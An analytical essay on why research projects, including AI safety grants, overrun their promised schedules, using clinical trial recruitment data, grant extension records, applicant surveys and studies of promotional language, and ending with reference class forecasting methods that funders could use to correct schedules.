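*Recruitment and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* (Walters et al., 2017) reviewed 151 HTA trials. It compared the more recent ones with two earlier samples, from *What influences recruitment to randomised controlled trials?* (McDonald et al., 2006) and *A reinvestigation of recruitment to randomised, controlled, multicenter trials* (Sully, Julious and Nicholl, 2013).

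| Review | Recruitment period | Trials | Got an extension | Cut their target | Met their original target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald and colleagues | 1994–2002 | 122 | 53% | 30% | 31% |
| Sully and colleagues | 2002–2008 | 73 | 45% | 12% | 55% |
| Walters and colleagues | 2009–2016 | 90 | 31% | 28% | 50% |

Extensions became much rarer, but between the second and third periods the share of trials that cut their recruitment target more than doubled, and the share that met their original target didn't rise. Some teams may have started running smaller trials instead of asking for more time, in which case the extension figures understate the shortfall.

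The samples aren't strictly comparable, because the first two include trials funded by the Medical Research Council and the third doesn't. In the second sample, 20 of the 31 HTA trials got an extension, compared with 12 of the 41 that the Medical Research Council funded. An extension rate depends on how readily a funder gives extra time as well as on how late its projects run. In the same sample, 55 per cent of the trials with an extension reached their target, compared with 54 per cent of those without one, though trials in trouble are presumably the ones that ask for more time.

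*Recruitment, consent and retention of participants in randomised controlled trials* (Jacques, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) extended the review to 388 trials that the NIHR published between 1997 and 2020, including Walters and colleagues' 151. Of these, 63 per cent met their final recruitment target, but about a third of those needed a longer recruitment period, leaving 166 trials (43 per cent) that met it without an extension. The share that met their original target in the original time must be lower still, because 30 per cent of all the trials changed their target, usually downwards.

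Of the 50 mental health and neurology trials in *Opportunities and challenges of delivering digital clinical trials*, 20 met their original recruitment target on time. Only one of the 20 finished early, by three months.

These shares are higher than Benjamin and his co-authors' 13 per cent, partly because they measure targets that are easier to meet. A trial can recruit its last patient on schedule and still finish late, since the team must then follow that patient for months. A team can also miss its registered date by a few weeks without needing a formal extension.

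According to White and Hind (2015), in *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research*, trial teams usually estimate recruitment time by dividing the number of patients they need by the number they expect to recruit each month across all centres. The result depends heavily on the recruitment rate per centre, which varies widely between trials. Among the trials Jacques and colleagues studied, the median target was 480 patients, the median number of centres was 17, and the median rate was 0.95 patients per centre per month. A trial with those values would take about 30 months to recruit. At the lower-quartile rate of 0.42 it would take about 67 months, and at the upper-quartile rate of 2.60 about 11.

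Researchers tend to overestimate how many suitable patients are available, a tendency known as Lasagna's law. One of White and Hind's interviewees described clinics that promise "five or six of those a month" and then deliver one or two, so the study takes three times as long as planned.

Trial designers may also be too optimistic about the treatment, which is a different error. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the effect the designers assume, so assuming twice the effect cuts the number to a quarter. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2011), in *Optimism bias leads to inconclusive results*, are among the researchers who attribute such assumptions to excess optimism. Benjamin and his co-authors point out that designers may instead be realistic about recruitment and choose the assumption that justifies the only trial they can fill. Either way, the assumption doesn't delay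 the trial and may even help it finish on time, because the team has fewer patients to recruit, but the trial could then be too small to settle the question.

### Extensions to research grants

Trials are only part of research, and grant extensions might give a wider view of delays. NIH lets grantees extend a project's final budget period once, by up to 12 months, without additional money. Many funders offer similar no-cost extensions, and the share of grants that use them would be a rough measure of lateness.

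The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *National Institutes of Health* (2025) that at least 12,000 awards, nearly a fifth of those under way in the 2023 fiscal year, were expected to end a budget period with more than a quarter of that period's money unspent. NIH officials told the auditors that grantees commonly blame trouble with recruitment and hiring, which can delay the research.

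Unspent money is an imperfect sign of delay, since a team may have budgeted too much. It would be a particularly poor sign in theoretical alignment research, where salaries are probably most of the cost. A group stuck on a theorem still pays its staff every month, so it spends its budget on schedule.

GAO doesn't report what share of NIH grants get extensions. Of the four institutes GAO examined, only the National Cancer Institute tracked unused balances across all its research project grants, and the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities recorded individual extensions but didn't total them. Figures for 2025 would also be hard to compare with other years because NIH changed its extension process in May and, according to *No-Cost Extension Functionality in eRA* (2025), let grantees start their own first extensions online again in August.

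*Challenges in the execution of public health research* describes a small Indian public health programme in which every fellow but one applied for a no-cost extension. Most of the projects had a 24-month term, and most of the requests were for six more months, a quarter of the planned time. Five fellows asked for more than two extensions, so some evidently underestimated the time they still needed when they made their first request.

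*Bursaries, writing grants and fellowships* covers 35 holders of one-year grants for research in Australian primary health care. About half needed support beyond the year. More than 80 per cent finished within two years, and six projects took up to 29 months. But the government's funding cycle had fixed the grants at one year, so the overrun reflects the funder's calendar more than the researchers' forecasts.

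### Projects that wait on a discovery

None of these studies covers AI safety grants, so funders have to judge how far the figures apply to them. The figures should apply best to alignment projects that resemble trials, such as an experiment that needs several hundred people to rate a model's answers. In such a project, the team knows what to do, and the main risk is that hiring and data collection go slowly.

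A long-shot project also has to wait for discoveries. Suppose a safety proof needs three intermediate results, and the team must prove each one before starting the next. Each year, the team has a 50 per cent chance of proving the result it is working on. Each result will most likely take one year, so the team promises the proof in three. It has a one in eight chance of finishing on time. The proof will take six years on average, and in about a third of cases it will take more than six.

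The on-time rate in this example is 12.5 per cent, close to the rate for the trials, even though the example leaves out ordinary delays such as resignations, illness and waiting for permits. It also assumes that all three results are true and that the team will eventually prove them, which nobody knows when the research is a long shot. The trial figures may therefore understate how late such agendas run.

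Some differences favour alignment research. Much of a trial's delay comes from people outside the team, such as busy family doctors with little reason to refer patients, and a group of four theorists doesn't depend on such people. The theorists may also find a shortcut, which a trial team that needs 480 patients cannot.

A speculative project can also more easily finish on time by delivering less. British trial teams that cut their targets had to state the new number. But if an alignment team promises a guarantee for a broad class of AI systems and after four years publishes one for a much narrower class, a record of dates would show no overrun.

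Safety funders most need to know how long the delays are, and even a complete record of which projects ran late would not show this. The two-year overrun in the opening example reduced the project's value by a third. If the chance of results arriving in time falls steadily as the delay grows, a six-month overrun would reduce the value by only about 8 per cent.

A funder that keeps its own record can also overestimate how often projects finish on time if it counts only the finished ones. Suppose it made ten four-year grants six years ago, and two teams finished on time, four finished late and four are still working. A third of the finished projects were on time, but only a fifth of all ten were. Because alignment is a young field, its finished projects will mostly be the quick ones for some years.

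## Whether applicants know, and whether competition rewards it

Records of finishing dates can show that research runs late, but not whether applicants expected it to. The three explanations for short schedules make different predictions about what applicants expected, and about two other things a funder could observe.

| Explanation | Applicants' private forecasts | Rejected projects that found other money | Tighter competition |
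|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere optimism | As short as the stated schedule | Overrun about as much as funded ones | Little change, unless poor odds deter all but the most hopeful |
| Optimizer's curse | As short as the stated schedule | Finish slightly early on average | Larger overruns |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Longer than the stated schedule | Overrun | Larger overruns |

Competition is the easiest of the three to observe, because many funders publish their selection rates, but it is the least useful. In the earlier pool of honest proposals, the average overrun roughly doubles when the funder accepts one proposal in ten instead of one in two.

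Tighter competition also strengthens the incentive to understate schedules. Suppose an applicant to that pool doesn't know how her proposal compares with the others, and cuts a year from her schedule. If the funder accepts half the proposals, this raises her chance of acceptance from 50 to 68 per cent. If it accepts one in ten, her chance rises from 10 to 21 per cent. To deter her, the expected loss from finishing late would have to exceed 27 per cent of the grant's value in the first case and 52 per cent in the second. Both deceit and the optimizer's curse could therefore make overruns grow with competition, so finding that pattern wouldn't show which was responsible.

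Rejected projects could in principle help show why funded projects run late. If the winner's curse were the only cause and the funder accepted one proposal in ten, the rejected projects would finish about two and a half months early on average. Both deceit and sincere optimism would make them late, so only applicants' private forecasts can distinguish the two.

### What applicants admit

Conix, De Block and Vaesen relied mostly on anecdotes when they argued that grant competitions push researchers to mislead people. They later worked with Steven De Peuter to survey people who had applied to the Research Foundation – Flanders, reviewed for it or sat on its panels (Conix, De Peuter and colleagues, 2023, *Questionable research practices in competitive grant funding*). The foundation is the main funder in the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, and it supported about a fifth of the projects that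 applied in 2021. In the autumn of 2022, 704 people completed the anonymous questionnaire, rating how often they had engaged in each of a list of questionable practices over the past ten years, from 1 (never) to 7 (almost always).

The most common practice was overstating confidence in the predictions in a proposal. Conix and colleagues count a rating of 2 or more as "at least sometimes" and 4 or more as regularly. On that scale, 75 per cent of those who answered had overstated their confidence at least sometimes, and 28 per cent had done so regularly. By comparison, 70 per cent had at least sometimes put too little effort into reviewing an application, and 21 per cent had regularly misspent money at the end of a project.

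These answers are evidence of knowledge as well as error, because people can only admit to overstating their confidence if they noticed doing it. A sincere optimist would truthfully answer "never". The real figures may also be higher, since the survey told respondents that it considered these practices questionable, and some may have been reluctant to confess. (The paper's abstract says that 12 per cent had engaged in none of the practices, but according to the results it was 12 people, or 2.4 per cent.)

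On the other hand, a rating of 2 could mean one lapse in ten years, and a researcher might count having written "we will show" when she meant "we hope to show". The question also wasn't about schedules. Most predictions in a proposal are probably about results, and a researcher who oversells a hypothesis may be careful about dates. The survey also didn't measure how large the overstatements were. If 28 per cent of applicants each cut a year from their schedules and everyone else wrote what they believed, this would shorten the average schedule by only about three months.

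Conix and colleagues couldn't calculate a response rate because they advertised the survey in a newsletter as well as by email. Three-quarters of the respondents worked in Europe. Some respondents will have applied to other funders too, but none of the questions were about AI safety or private philanthropy.

### "Decide later what's actually possible"

Group discussions give a better idea of what researchers think they are doing. In *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice*, Meirmans (2024) describes sessions she ran in 2018 in the Netherlands, where 20 to 30 per cent of grant applications succeeded, and in Switzerland, where 50 to 60 per cent did. Participants from medicine, the natural sciences and the humanities typed anonymous answers about how competitive funding affects science, then commented on one another's answers.

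Meirmans analysed the answers of 53 researchers and concluded that funding can lead to "predictable, fashionable, short-sighted, and overpromising science". A junior Dutch natural scientist assumed nobody does exactly what the grant says: "You write a cool proposal and decide later what's actually possible." A senior Dutch medical researcher described the familiar practice of running the experiments before writing the grant. A junior Swiss scientist's list of faults included exaggerating the impact of research in proposals.

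The person who made the "cool proposal" remark doesn't fit any row of the table, because every row is for applicants who have a private forecast. Someone who decides later what is possible may not have one. If she writes "four years" because the call funds four years, she conceals nothing, but the funder can't learn anything from the figure. If someone asked her in confidence how long the work would take, she might have to work it out for the first time.

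Meirmans had planned to compare the two countries to see whether competition increases questionable practices such as selective reporting. In pilot interviews, few researchers saw a direct connection, so she asked a broader question. The Dutch participants were more vocal about the harm that funding does, as one would expect if competition encourages overselling. But the Dutch government also steers research more than the Swiss government, and Meirmans thinks this explains part of the difference. Only four of the 53 wrote that competition could lead to outright misconduct, and one of them admitted relying on hearsay.

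The Flemish survey contains a similar hint. Life and biomedical scientists were more likely than researchers in other fields to engage regularly in at least one questionable practice. They had also submitted more applications and more often lacked money for their work. Conix and colleagues think competition may explain the difference, but they did not preregister this comparison and treat it as a pattern for others to test.

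### Forecasts with nothing to sell

The best evidence that applicants believe their schedules comes from a survey of clinical trial investigators by Benjamin and his co-authors. Even with no grant at stake, the investigators put the chance of finishing by the registered date at 72 per cent, when the true rate was 13 per cent.

Investigators who knowingly registered an impossible date should have given themselves a low chance of meeting it. Suppose those who knew put their chance at 20 per cent and the rest put theirs at 85. The average would be 72 if a fifth of the investigators knew. These figures are invented, but they show that the average is compatible with some deceit alongside a great deal of sincere optimism, as is the Flemish survey.

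At most, roughly a third of the error could have been deliberate. A proposal that presents its finishing date as certain claims a 100 per cent chance of finishing by then, 87 points above the true rate of 13 per cent. The investigators privately put the chance at 72 per cent, so 59 of those points were honest error. That leaves at most 28 points of knowing exaggeration.

This calculation assumes that the investigators reported what they believed. Someone who has promised a date to a funder, a hospital and her own staff may repeat it just as confidently in a survey out of habit, or because she has come to believe it. The survey reached investigators around the time they registered their trials, and many had presumably written their proposals well before that, so it can't show what they believed while they were competing for the money. Some may have knowingly shortened the schedule in the proposal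 and then registered a more realistic date, which the survey would miss.

### Promotional words and funding decisions

Whatever applicants believe, competition could reward those who make the most flattering claims. The closest evidence is about word choice. In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024) analysed the full text of 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. They also had about 3,200 applications that researchers at a leading US university had sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of research outside medicine. Most studies of grants cover only funded proposals, but these data included rejected ones.

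For each proposal, Peng and colleagues calculated the percentage of words that appear on a list of 139 promotional terms, such as "unique", "groundbreaking" and "revolutionary". A word qualified for the list if writers could remove it or replace it with a neutral one without losing information. About one word in a hundred was promotional. After controlling for factors including the applicant's publications, past grants, age and gender, each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with about 46 per cent higher odds of winning funding from the foundation. The predicted chance of funding rose from 11 per cent for the least promotional proposals to 21 per cent for the most promotional.

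Much the same team reported similar results for medical research in *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The odds ratios were 1.47 for the foundation and 1.51 for the NIH, where 1 would mean no difference. The data appear to overlap with those of Peng and colleagues, so this is not an independent confirmation.

These ratios sound large partly because they describe an increase of one percentage point, which would double the number of promotional words in a typical proposal. The standard deviation was only 0.4 points. With an odds ratio of 1.47, a proposal one standard deviation more promotional than average would have a 19.7 per cent chance of being funded, compared with the foundation's usual 17.4 per cent. Before any adjustment, promotional words made up 1.02 per cent of the text in funded applications and 0.98 per cent in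 unfunded ones, a difference of about one word in an application of average length.

The link between promotional language and funding may not be causal. People may call their work novel because it is, and Peng and colleagues found that proposals with more promotional words also scored higher on a measure of novelty. The measure rates how unusual a proposal's combination of references is. But it didn't predict funding, so novelty of this kind can't explain why promotional proposals did better. Reviewers could be responding to something else that goes with confident language, such as strong early results or help from an experienced grant office.

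In a computer experiment, Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms and had a language model rate how positive each sentence sounded. With all the words replaced, about nine in ten of the US proposals scored as less positive. No reviewer read the altered proposals, so the experiment can't show whether the words affect decisions. Qiu and colleagues call for causal studies to test this.

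*The effect of writing style on success in grant applications* also reports that features of the text raise reviewers' scores but explain only a moderate part of the variation.

Some of the words on the list concern time, including "fastest", "timely" and "immediate", but neither team analysed them separately. Researchers may be more cautious about stretching a date than about using promotional words, because anyone can check whether a project finished in four years, while it is hard to hold an applicant to "revolutionary". Promotional words might even help a funder. Among funded projects, those with more promotional proposals went on to publish slightly more papers, in journals whose articles get more citations. If the words partly reflect merit, rewarding them does little harm, whereas a knowingly shortened schedule gives the funder no true information about the project.

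Peng and colleagues cite a count of about 6,000 promotional words per million in successful NIH proposals in 1985 and 13,000 in 2020. Applicants may be copying what they think wins, in which case each promotional word probably impresses reviewers less than it used to. Schedules could change in the same way, with each generation of applicants promising slightly earlier dates because the last one did, but nobody seems to have tracked promised dates over time.

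### Do panels respond to the proposal at all?

Other evidence suggests that exaggeration does little to help applicants win funding. Conix and colleagues preregistered the prediction that researchers with higher success rates would report more questionable practices. Among 493 respondents, they found no such link, and the estimated relationship was slightly negative.

This is weak evidence about overstated predictions, because the analysis combined all the practices on the applicants' and reviewers' lists. Many of those, such as putting little effort into a review, can't help anyone win a grant. Unsuccessful applicants may also exaggerate more because they keep losing. If so, exaggeration could raise each person's chances even though those who exaggerate most have the lowest success rates. Respondents also estimated their own success rates, and may have overestimated them.

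An experiment at the Dutch Research Council avoids these problems by changing what reviewers see. *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?* (Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2024) used the first round of a 2018 competition for €800,000 grants to early-career researchers in the social sciences and humanities. The council recruited a second set of panellists to score the same 182 applications, and their scores did not affect who got the money. About half of these panellists, chosen at random, received the full proposal and the applicant's CV. The others received the CV and a one-paragraph summary of the research.

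If the proposal text matters, panellists who read it should agree with the regular panel, whose members had all read it, more often than panellists who saw only the summary. When both panellists had the full text, they ranked a pair of applications in the same order 58.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent when one had only the summary. Random ordering would give 50 per cent. The difference of 3.7 points could easily be chance (p = 0.43), and a second comparison, of how far apart the scores were, showed a very slight difference in the opposite direction.

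Even when both panellists had read the proposals, their scores for the proposed research alone ranked the same proposal higher only 53.4 per cent of the time. A detail such as the timetable seems unlikely to win grants reliably when reviewers agree so little.

An ambitious schedule might still affect scores. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest effect. It also measured agreement among panellists, which would not rise if they reacted to the text in different ways. If half of them rewarded an ambitious timetable and the other half distrusted it, reading the proposal would change everyone's scores without making them agree more often. But if most panellists shared a preference for short schedules, agreement should have risen, so the result is weak evidence against such a preference.

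The panellists without the full text still had the summary, which could contain the most important promise. Every reviewer would see "a working method within four years" in the first paragraph, though they might all miss the same date in a chart at the back. The experiment also covered only the first cut, before outside experts read the proposals. Social science panels have little reason to care about a finishing date, but an AI safety reviewer who expects advanced AI within a few years has a strong reason to. The reward for a short schedule could therefore be larger in alignment than in the Dutch competition.

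Applicants proposing long shots may also feel more pressure to make their projects look feasible. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on competitive funding, describes a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research. The bias was strongest in the first round, when panel members had only a CV and a brief description of the project. It is unclear whether a short schedule would help or hurt an applicant with such reviewers. It might reassure them that she knows what to do, or it might convince them that she has not understood how hard the problem is.

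### Proposals written with language models

Applicants increasingly use language models to help word their proposals. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, collected every proposal that two large US universities sent to the NIH and the NSF for projects starting between 2021 and 2025, about 4,100 and 1,600 respectively. They used word choice to estimate how much of each abstract a language model had written or altered. For comparison, they used abstracts from 2021, before such tools were common, and versions of those abstracts rewritten by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

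AI use in proposals rose sharply from 2023. Some abstracts showed almost no trace of it, while another large group showed traces in about 10 to 15 per cent of their sentences. At the NIH, going from the 25th to the 75th percentile of use was associated with a funding chance about 4 percentage points higher. This analysis compared proposals from the same researcher, so the result can't simply reflect better scientists using more AI. At the NSF, there was no significant difference.

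According to Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (2026), the difference between the agencies remained when the team looked only at biomedical research, which both fund. Qian suggests that the difference might come from the NIH's preference for strong preliminary results.

The 4 points may not be an effect of the AI. Researchers may use the models more on the proposals they care about most, and those could be better in other ways. Qian and colleagues removed the 139 promotional terms from the texts and repeated their estimates of AI use. The estimates hardly changed, so they don't just reflect promotional words, but this test doesn't show whether those words helped the proposals win.

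Abstracts with more AI involvement were also more similar to what the agency had funded the year before. Applicants who let a model draft the timetable might likewise get one that resembles past proposals. This could restrain the most hopeful researchers, but the timetable would also carry over any optimism in those earlier schedules, and its dates would be even weaker evidence of what the applicant expects. This is a guess, because Qian and colleagues looked only at abstracts. Their measure may also miss text from newer models, whose style differs from GPT-3.5's.

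In Gross and Bergstrom's model, reviewers judge an idea by the quality of its proposal. They can no longer do so if a language model can write up any idea well. The NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicants' original work. This policy may discourage some applicants from using AI, but it doesn't help reviewers judge whether four years is enough.

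### Testing the schedule itself

None of these studies changed only the schedule in a proposal, so they don't show whether a shorter schedule raises the chance of an award. A funder could test this with old proposals, if the applicants agreed. It would make two copies of each, identical except that one schedules four years of work and the other six, at the same total cost. Different reviewers would score the two copies, as the extra panellists did in the Dutch experiment, so that the scores affected nobody's grant.

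The reviewers should also say how long they think the work will take. If the four-year copies score higher and reviewers believe the stated schedule, understating the schedule works by misleading them. If reviewers expect both copies to take about six years but still score the four-year copy higher, they are rewarding ambition rather than speed. If the scores don't differ, applicants who shorten their schedules gain nothing, although they may think they do.

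Such an experiment needs more proposals than one AI safety funder is likely to have. With one reviewer per copy, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation in scores would require about 390 proposals if two reviewers' scores for the same proposal are uncorrelated, or about 310 if their correlation is 0.2. Several funders could pool their old proposals. They would do better to use their own reviewers than to rely on a result from medicine, because the reviewers' views on when advanced AI will arrive may affect how much they value speed.

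In *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Bento (2025) registered a field experiment to test whether different ways of measuring a proposal's merits can reveal reviewers' aversion to risk. NIH reviewers rate several aspects of a proposal and then give one overall score, which combines how risky the project is with how much it could achieve. Reviewers may mix up speed and feasibility in the same way, and scoring them separately would show which score a short schedule raises.

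A funder could more easily test whether applicants know that their schedules are too short. It could tell a random half of its applicants that reviewers will see their schedule, and tell the other half that staff will remove it before review and use it only for planning. Because the split is random, any difference between the two groups' average schedules would come from what applicants think reviewers want. If the hidden schedules averaged six years and the visible ones five, competition would have shortened schedules by a year. If the hidden schedules also proved too short, that part of the overrun would be an honest mistake.

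If schedules vary as much as in the pool of proposals above, about 70 applicants in each half would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-year difference. The funder would have to keep its promise to hide the date from reviewers, and convince applicants that it will. Applicants who suspect that reviewers will see the date will shorten it as usual, and the two halves will look the same.

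## How AI safety funders could correct the estimates they receive

To correct an applicant's schedule, a funder needs a record of what earlier applicants promised and when they finished. It doesn't need to know whether the applicant was optimistic, unlucky or dishonest. AI safety funders already collect part of this record.

### What funders ask about time

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, spends far more on AI safety than any other philanthropic funder. According to the table in *ai safety funder bulletin*, it gave $400 million in 226 grants in 2025, while Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, gave $60 million.

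Applicants to Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) for technical AI safety research first sent a 300-word expression of interest. Only those whom staff invited to continue had to supply a timeline, so the schedule played no formal part in the first round of selection. Individual projects would typically last between six months and two years. The funder also invited new moonshots for aligning superintelligence, but set a high bar for them and encouraged applicants with a choice of topics to pick another.

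Proposals for these short grants leave out the most important estimate for long-shot research, which is when it will produce a usable method. An applicant may accurately describe a two-year project that is part of an eight-year agenda. The funder then has a good schedule for the grant but has to ask separately when the method would be usable.

Other funders also prefer short commitments. In Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, first grants typically ran for one or two years, with renewal once there was more evidence of success. Coefficient also looked for signs of good planning in organisations that wanted unrestricted money, such as a history of finishing projects on time and within budget. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) offered up to $5 million or more for projects lasting one to three years.

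The Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves judgments about schedules to its recommenders. According to a comment on *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, each recommender draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good each further dollar would do, and software allocates money to the highest values first. Recommenders who doubt a timetable can lower the curve, but the curve doesn't show how long they expect the work to take. The review itself urges the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's grant programme, to publish a database of its grants. If the database included promised dates, outsiders could compare them with results.

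The Long-Term Future Fund mostly supports individuals. A comment on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) put the fund's median AI safety grant in 2022 at $19,000, compared with $239,000 at Open Philanthropy. The fund's managers have said they score each application from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average passes a threshold. That one number combines the chance of success, the value of the work and its timing.

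AI safety funders rarely seem to publish selection rates. Coefficient set no maximum or minimum number of awards in its governance call, so the rate depended on who applied. Outside the field, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that the blog's general grants programme funded 42 of 654 applications, or 6.4 per cent. If a funder chose 6.4 per cent of the earlier pool of honest proposals by schedule alone, the winners would overrun by about two years on average. Each funder can work out its own rate from its files.

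### What funders record

Open Philanthropy began writing down numerical forecasts in early 2016 to make the predictions behind its decisions explicit, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. Staff who recommend a grant can add predictions to their write-up, such as a 70 per cent chance that the grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year, and later mark each one true or false.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 ready for scoring, they had marked 743 as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217. The clinical trial investigators scored 0.52 on their completion dates, but the staff's predictions covered many kinds of event, including new hires and grant renewals, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

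About half of the predicted events happened, so giving every event that same chance would have scored 0.25. The staff improved on this by 0.037 because they gave more likely events higher probabilities, and lost only about 0.004 through over- or underconfidence. Their forecasts were about right on average but didn't separate successes from failures very well. Prieto reports that most of the forecasts took seconds or minutes.

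He also found that staff were overconfident when they gave an event more than a 90 per cent chance, since such events happened only slightly more than half the time. But this finding is weak because it rests on just eight scored predictions.

The record has other gaps. The person who made a prediction usually scores it too. Scoring was overdue for 487 predictions, in many cases because staff were waiting for a renewal decision. Only 13 per cent of predictions were for four or more years ahead. Those were about as accurate as the shorter-range ones, though Prieto suspects that staff avoided long-range questions that seemed too hard.

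Open Philanthropy logged predictions only after it had approved a grant, which is the most serious gap in its data for correcting schedules. GiveWell, which funds global health charities, built a similar database of 660 grant forecasts from 2021 to 2023, 198 of which had results when it reviewed them. Neither database was designed to compare the dates applicants proposed with the actual dates.

The Long-Term Future Fund has kept a different type of record. A commenter on the 2023 post about alignment grantmaking asked for a list of the fund's accomplishments compared with its past goals and promises, and the fund pointed to its payout reports and public grants database. Those could show what a grant paid for, but a reader would have to find out separately when each project finished.

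### The argument over scoring rubrics

In 2025 an applicant rejected by several of these funders complained on a forum that the major AI safety funders applied no formal criteria to most AI governance proposals. He wanted them to publish rubrics that award fixed points for specified achievements, as some US homelessness programmes do. He acknowledged that Open Philanthropy publishes a list of considerations, but objected that it weighs them "holistically" and that its rejection letter contained no scores.

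He also reported what fund managers had told him. One doubted that any functional fund has formalised criteria. Another thought cost-effectiveness was so hard to estimate correctly that managers mostly have to make qualitative best guesses. A third worried that groups would pursue explicit targets at the expense of good work, for example by holding hundreds of low-quality meetings. The critic answered that a funder can score quality too, and can overrule the total score if it explains why.

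*Our grantmaking process*, from an AI risk fund, lists a clear theory of change and a track record among the qualities its grantmakers look for, though it adds that they hold a broad range of views on the dangers of AI.

A rubric would help applicants know what a funder wants, but it wouldn't correct their schedules. If it gave five points for finishing within four years, more applicants would promise four years. The funder could instead award those points based on its own estimate of the completion date, but then it would need a way to make that estimate.

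### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's duration from the record of similar finished projects instead of from the project's own plan. Antler and Bachi (2024), in *Naive Calibration*, note that researchers, government agencies and professional associations recommend it to counter optimism bias. The UK Department for Transport has used it to appraise the cost and construction time of large transport projects.

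The forecaster first chooses a class of similar projects, such as tunnels or railways. The next step is to collect how far each one overran. Say a funder finds ten comparable research projects, and they took the following multiples of their stated schedules:

1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0

The funder then applies this distribution to the new project. If the team has promised to finish in four years and nothing distinguishes the project from the other ten, it has a 50 per cent chance of finishing within about six years (1.5 times the schedule) and an 80 per cent chance of finishing within eight. Its chance of finishing within four years is about 10 per cent, because only one of the ten earlier projects finished on time.

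The funder might move a project up or down the list, but only for a feature that was associated with shorter or longer overruns in the class. "This team is unusually good" isn't a sufficient reason, because the funder presumably thought the same of the other ten teams.

The distribution is more useful than the average. A funder that needs a method before a certain date will want the eight-year figure, while one planning its spending may want the average, which is 1.69 times the schedule, or 6.8 years. The middle of the list is also easier to find when some projects haven't finished. If the two slowest teams were still working after 2.2 times their planned period, the funder couldn't calculate an average, but the six-year and eight-year figures would stay the same.

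### Which class a long shot belongs to

No class fits a long-shot alignment agenda well.

| Candidate class | In its favour | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | Thousands of registered dates | They wait for patients more than for discoveries |
| The funder's own safety grants | Same field and same incentives | Mostly one or two years long, and the finished ones are the quick ones |
| Long theoretical programmes in older fields | They wait for discoveries | People remember the successes, and few leaders stated a date at the start |
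| The applicant's earlier projects | Same habits of estimating | Few of them, and probably smaller |
| Large engineering projects | Long, with well-documented overruns | Builders know most of the steps in advance |

Unlike railway projects, most long-shot research agendas never succeed. A failed agenda has no finishing date, and a funder that recorded its duration as infinite would learn nothing about schedules. It is better to estimate separately the chance that an agenda works and how long it would take if it does. Only successful agendas provide direct evidence for the second estimate, and there are almost none in alignment. Funders can use milestones as a substitute, since even a team that never reaches a safety proof may publish a first intermediate result, and funders can compare the publication date with the team's plan.

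A funder can still learn something from several poor reference classes by using them together. If their estimates range from five to eight years for a project that promises four, then in the opening example, where each extra year lowers the chance of arriving in time by ten percentage points, that chance is between 20 and 50 per cent instead of 60. A funder that would support the project even at 20 per cent can stop there. If it wouldn't, the choice of class matters, and it can look for better data.

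The funder should choose the reference class before reading the proposals. Otherwise an applicant, or a programme officer who likes a proposal, can look for the class with the shortest overruns.

### Does AI assistance make the record too pessimistic?

Researchers with AI tools may work faster than the people in any historical class. How much faster depends on how much of the work the tools can speed up. If past projects took six years, and AI makes half of the work three times as fast, a new one would take 3 + 1 = 4 years. If AI speeds up only a fifth of the work by the same factor, the project would take 4.8 + 0.4 = 5.2 years.

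An average of past project durations goes out of date as AI speeds up research, but the average ratio of actual to planned duration may not. If AI shortens both the plan and the work by a third, a team that would once have promised six years and taken nine will promise four and take six, and the ratio is still 1.5. An applicant who promises four years today has probably counted on AI help, so a funder that also lowers the ratio because of AI would count that help twice. Lowering the ratio makes sense only if AI speeds up the research by more than applicants expect.

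A big speed-up from AI may also come too late. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy thought it prudent to prepare for the chance that within a few years AI systems could automate most of the tasks that knowledge workers do now. Such AI would greatly shorten an alignment project, but it may be the kind that the project was supposed to make safe. A team that relies on it to finish in year four could deliver its method after developers have released the system.

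A funder can ask applicants for two completion dates, one assuming today's AI tools and one assuming the tools they expect to have. The gap between the dates shows how much of the schedule depends on the applicants' forecast of AI progress, which the funder can replace with its own forecast.

### What a uniform uplift changes

The simplest correction is an uplift, a fixed percentage that the funder adds to every estimate. Like the multiplier of 1.5 discussed earlier, it leaves the schedules in the same order, so a funder that would have picked the wrong team will still pick that team.

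The uplift does help funders budget. A funder with $20 million might support five four-year projects that cost $1 million a year each. If the projects take six years, the funder will need another $10 million or leave all five unfinished. With the uplift, it would budget six years for each project, start three, and have $2 million left over.

Correcting a project's schedule also gives a more accurate estimate of the chance that its results will arrive in time. A funder that compares alignment research with other uses of its money needs that estimate, even if it wouldn't change how the funder ranks the alignment projects.

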